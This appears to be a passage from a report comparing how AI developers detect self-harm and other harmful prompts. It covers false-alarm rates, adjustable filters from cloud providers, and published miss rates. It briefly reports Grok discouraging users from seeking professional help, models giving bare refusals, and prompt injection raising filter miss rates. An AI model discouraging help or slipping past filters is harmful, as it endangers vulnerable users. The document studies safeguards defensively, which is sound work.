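Many more false alarms are also tolerable when a flag triggers only a mild response. In the sample from Markov and colleagues, 0.04% of prompts contained self-harm content. A detector that caught 95% of those prompts and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would raise about 53 false alarms for every correct flag.

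| | Per million prompts |
|---|---|
| Self-harm content flagged | 380 |
| Self-harm content missed | 20 |
| Other prompts flagged | about 20,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the flags are correct. Blocking 20,000 harmless prompts would be unacceptable, but having the model answer them more carefully would inconvenience users very little. Showing a crisis line for every flag would be better than blocking but worse than extra care, because people who see it whenever they enter a sad song lyric may learn to ignore it.

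### Detecting distress across a conversation

A person in distress may never mention suicide, and each of their messages could be harmless by itself. For example, they might describe losing a job, say a few messages later that their family would be better off without them, and then ask how many tablets are in a standard packet.

OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations like this, in which the danger is clear only from the wider context. It also tests the model with a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from different conversations. GPT-6 Astra did significantly better than its predecessor on all these tests, but they measure whether the main model responds safely, not how often a detector notices the problem.

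The user's age can also change the right response. When OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, it applies stricter rules on subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Its models should encourage teenagers who need support to contact a parent, teacher or counsellor. A classifier that receives only the latest message can't apply these rules unless another part of the system supplies the user's age.

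xAI publishes a failure rate for self-harm, again for the whole system. In its test for Grok 4.6, the model fails if it helps with self-harm, refuses without directing the user to help, or doesn't understand a message that implies a crisis. This is a sensible definition because a bare refusal counts as a failure. xAI reports that the failure rate was 0.50% for Grok 4.5 and 0.84% for Grok 4.6. In a test of 1,000 conversations, that would be a rise from 5 failures to about 8, which could easily be chance.

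An outside assessment from January 2026 was far more critical. Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that Grok directed users to help only after the most explicit mentions of self-harm, and that it discouraged people from seeking professional help. The assessment predates Grok 4.5, so xAI may have fixed some of these problems. The assessment may also have involved subtler signs of distress than xAI's test. If most of xAI's test conversations were explicit, an overall failure rate under 1% would not show that Grok handles subtler ones well.

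These results strongly support giving self-harm its own rules, threshold and response, though a single model with a self-harm score would also allow this. They don't show whether a separate detector catches more self-harm content than a classifier for all harms.

The best argument for a separate detector may be that it needs different information. A user's age and warning signs from earlier conversations matter for detecting self-harm risk, but a chemical weapons filter can usually work without them. A separate detector also lets the developer limit which part of the system receives these personal details. Anthropic's check for child sexual abuse images is a clearer example of a specialized input. It converts each uploaded image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with a database of hashes of known abuse images. A general harm classifier would not do this matching, although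 the method can't find images that are missing from the database.

### Filters that customers can adjust

Companies that build products on another company's model often need different filters from a public chatbot. A hospital may have to discuss injuries in detail, and a crisis service has to discuss suicide. In 2025, cloud services therefore let customers adjust some filter categories separately, though the options may have changed since.

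| Service | Categories | Setting | Limits on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini API | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content | Threshold for the probability of harm | Protections against core harms, such as those to child safety, always stay on |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | Severity: safe, low, medium or high | Turning the filters off completely requires Microsoft's approval |
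| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct, prompt attacks | Filter strength: none, low, medium or high | — |

Google's setting is a threshold on the probability that content is harmful, so it can let through content that has a small chance of being extremely harmful. Microsoft's is a threshold on severity, so it can block a medical description that is graphic but harmless. The cost-weighted rule for blocking requires both probability and severity.

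The list of categories matters as much as the settings. A crisis service on Azure could relax the self-harm filter without changing the violence filter. On a platform with no separate self-harm category, the same service might have to relax a broader filter that also covers other dangers.

Developers tend to vet customers before relaxing a filter on the most dangerous subjects. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives approved security workers fewer refusals on defensive tasks. OpenAI found that the programme raised GPT-6 Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% for code that demonstrates a vulnerability, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for authorized practice attacks. On a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, the model still completed only 3.5%. The programme therefore opens up part of the cyber category rather than turning off the whole filter.

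Customers may eventually be able to define their own categories for probes too. Alfano and colleagues hope to develop probes that take a description of the behaviour to detect, so that nobody has to train a new probe for each policy. For now, their probe applies one fixed cyber policy to one model.

### Comparing the developers

The error rates below come from different tests, so they can't rank the companies. A dash marks a missing figure or detail.

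| Developer | Category | Design | Action after a flag | Published error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry | Topic classifiers, then a reasoning model | Block, possible account review | 5.2% missed in a hard biology test (GPT-5.6) |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity | Topic classifiers, then a reasoning model | Block, possible account review | 18.4% missed in a hard test (GPT-5.6) |
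| OpenAI | Self-harm | Small classifier, then a reasoning model | Response depends on the taxonomy | — |
| Anthropic | Biology | Classifier for the subject | Fallback on Fable 5.2 | — |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity | Classifiers for the subject | Fallback on Fable 5.2 | Under 1% missed for one known technique (Fable 5) |
| Anthropic | Self-harm | — | Supportive reply, through training | — |
| Google | Cybersecurity | Probes on Gemini's activations | — | — |
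| xAI | Biology | Input filter | Refusal | 3% missed, 20% with prompt injection (Grok 4.1) |
| xAI | Chemistry | Input filter | Refusal | 0% missed, 12% with prompt injection (Grok 4.1) |
| xAI | Self-harm | Filters on some products, plus model training | Refusal with directions to help | 0.84% failures for the whole system (Grok 4.6) |
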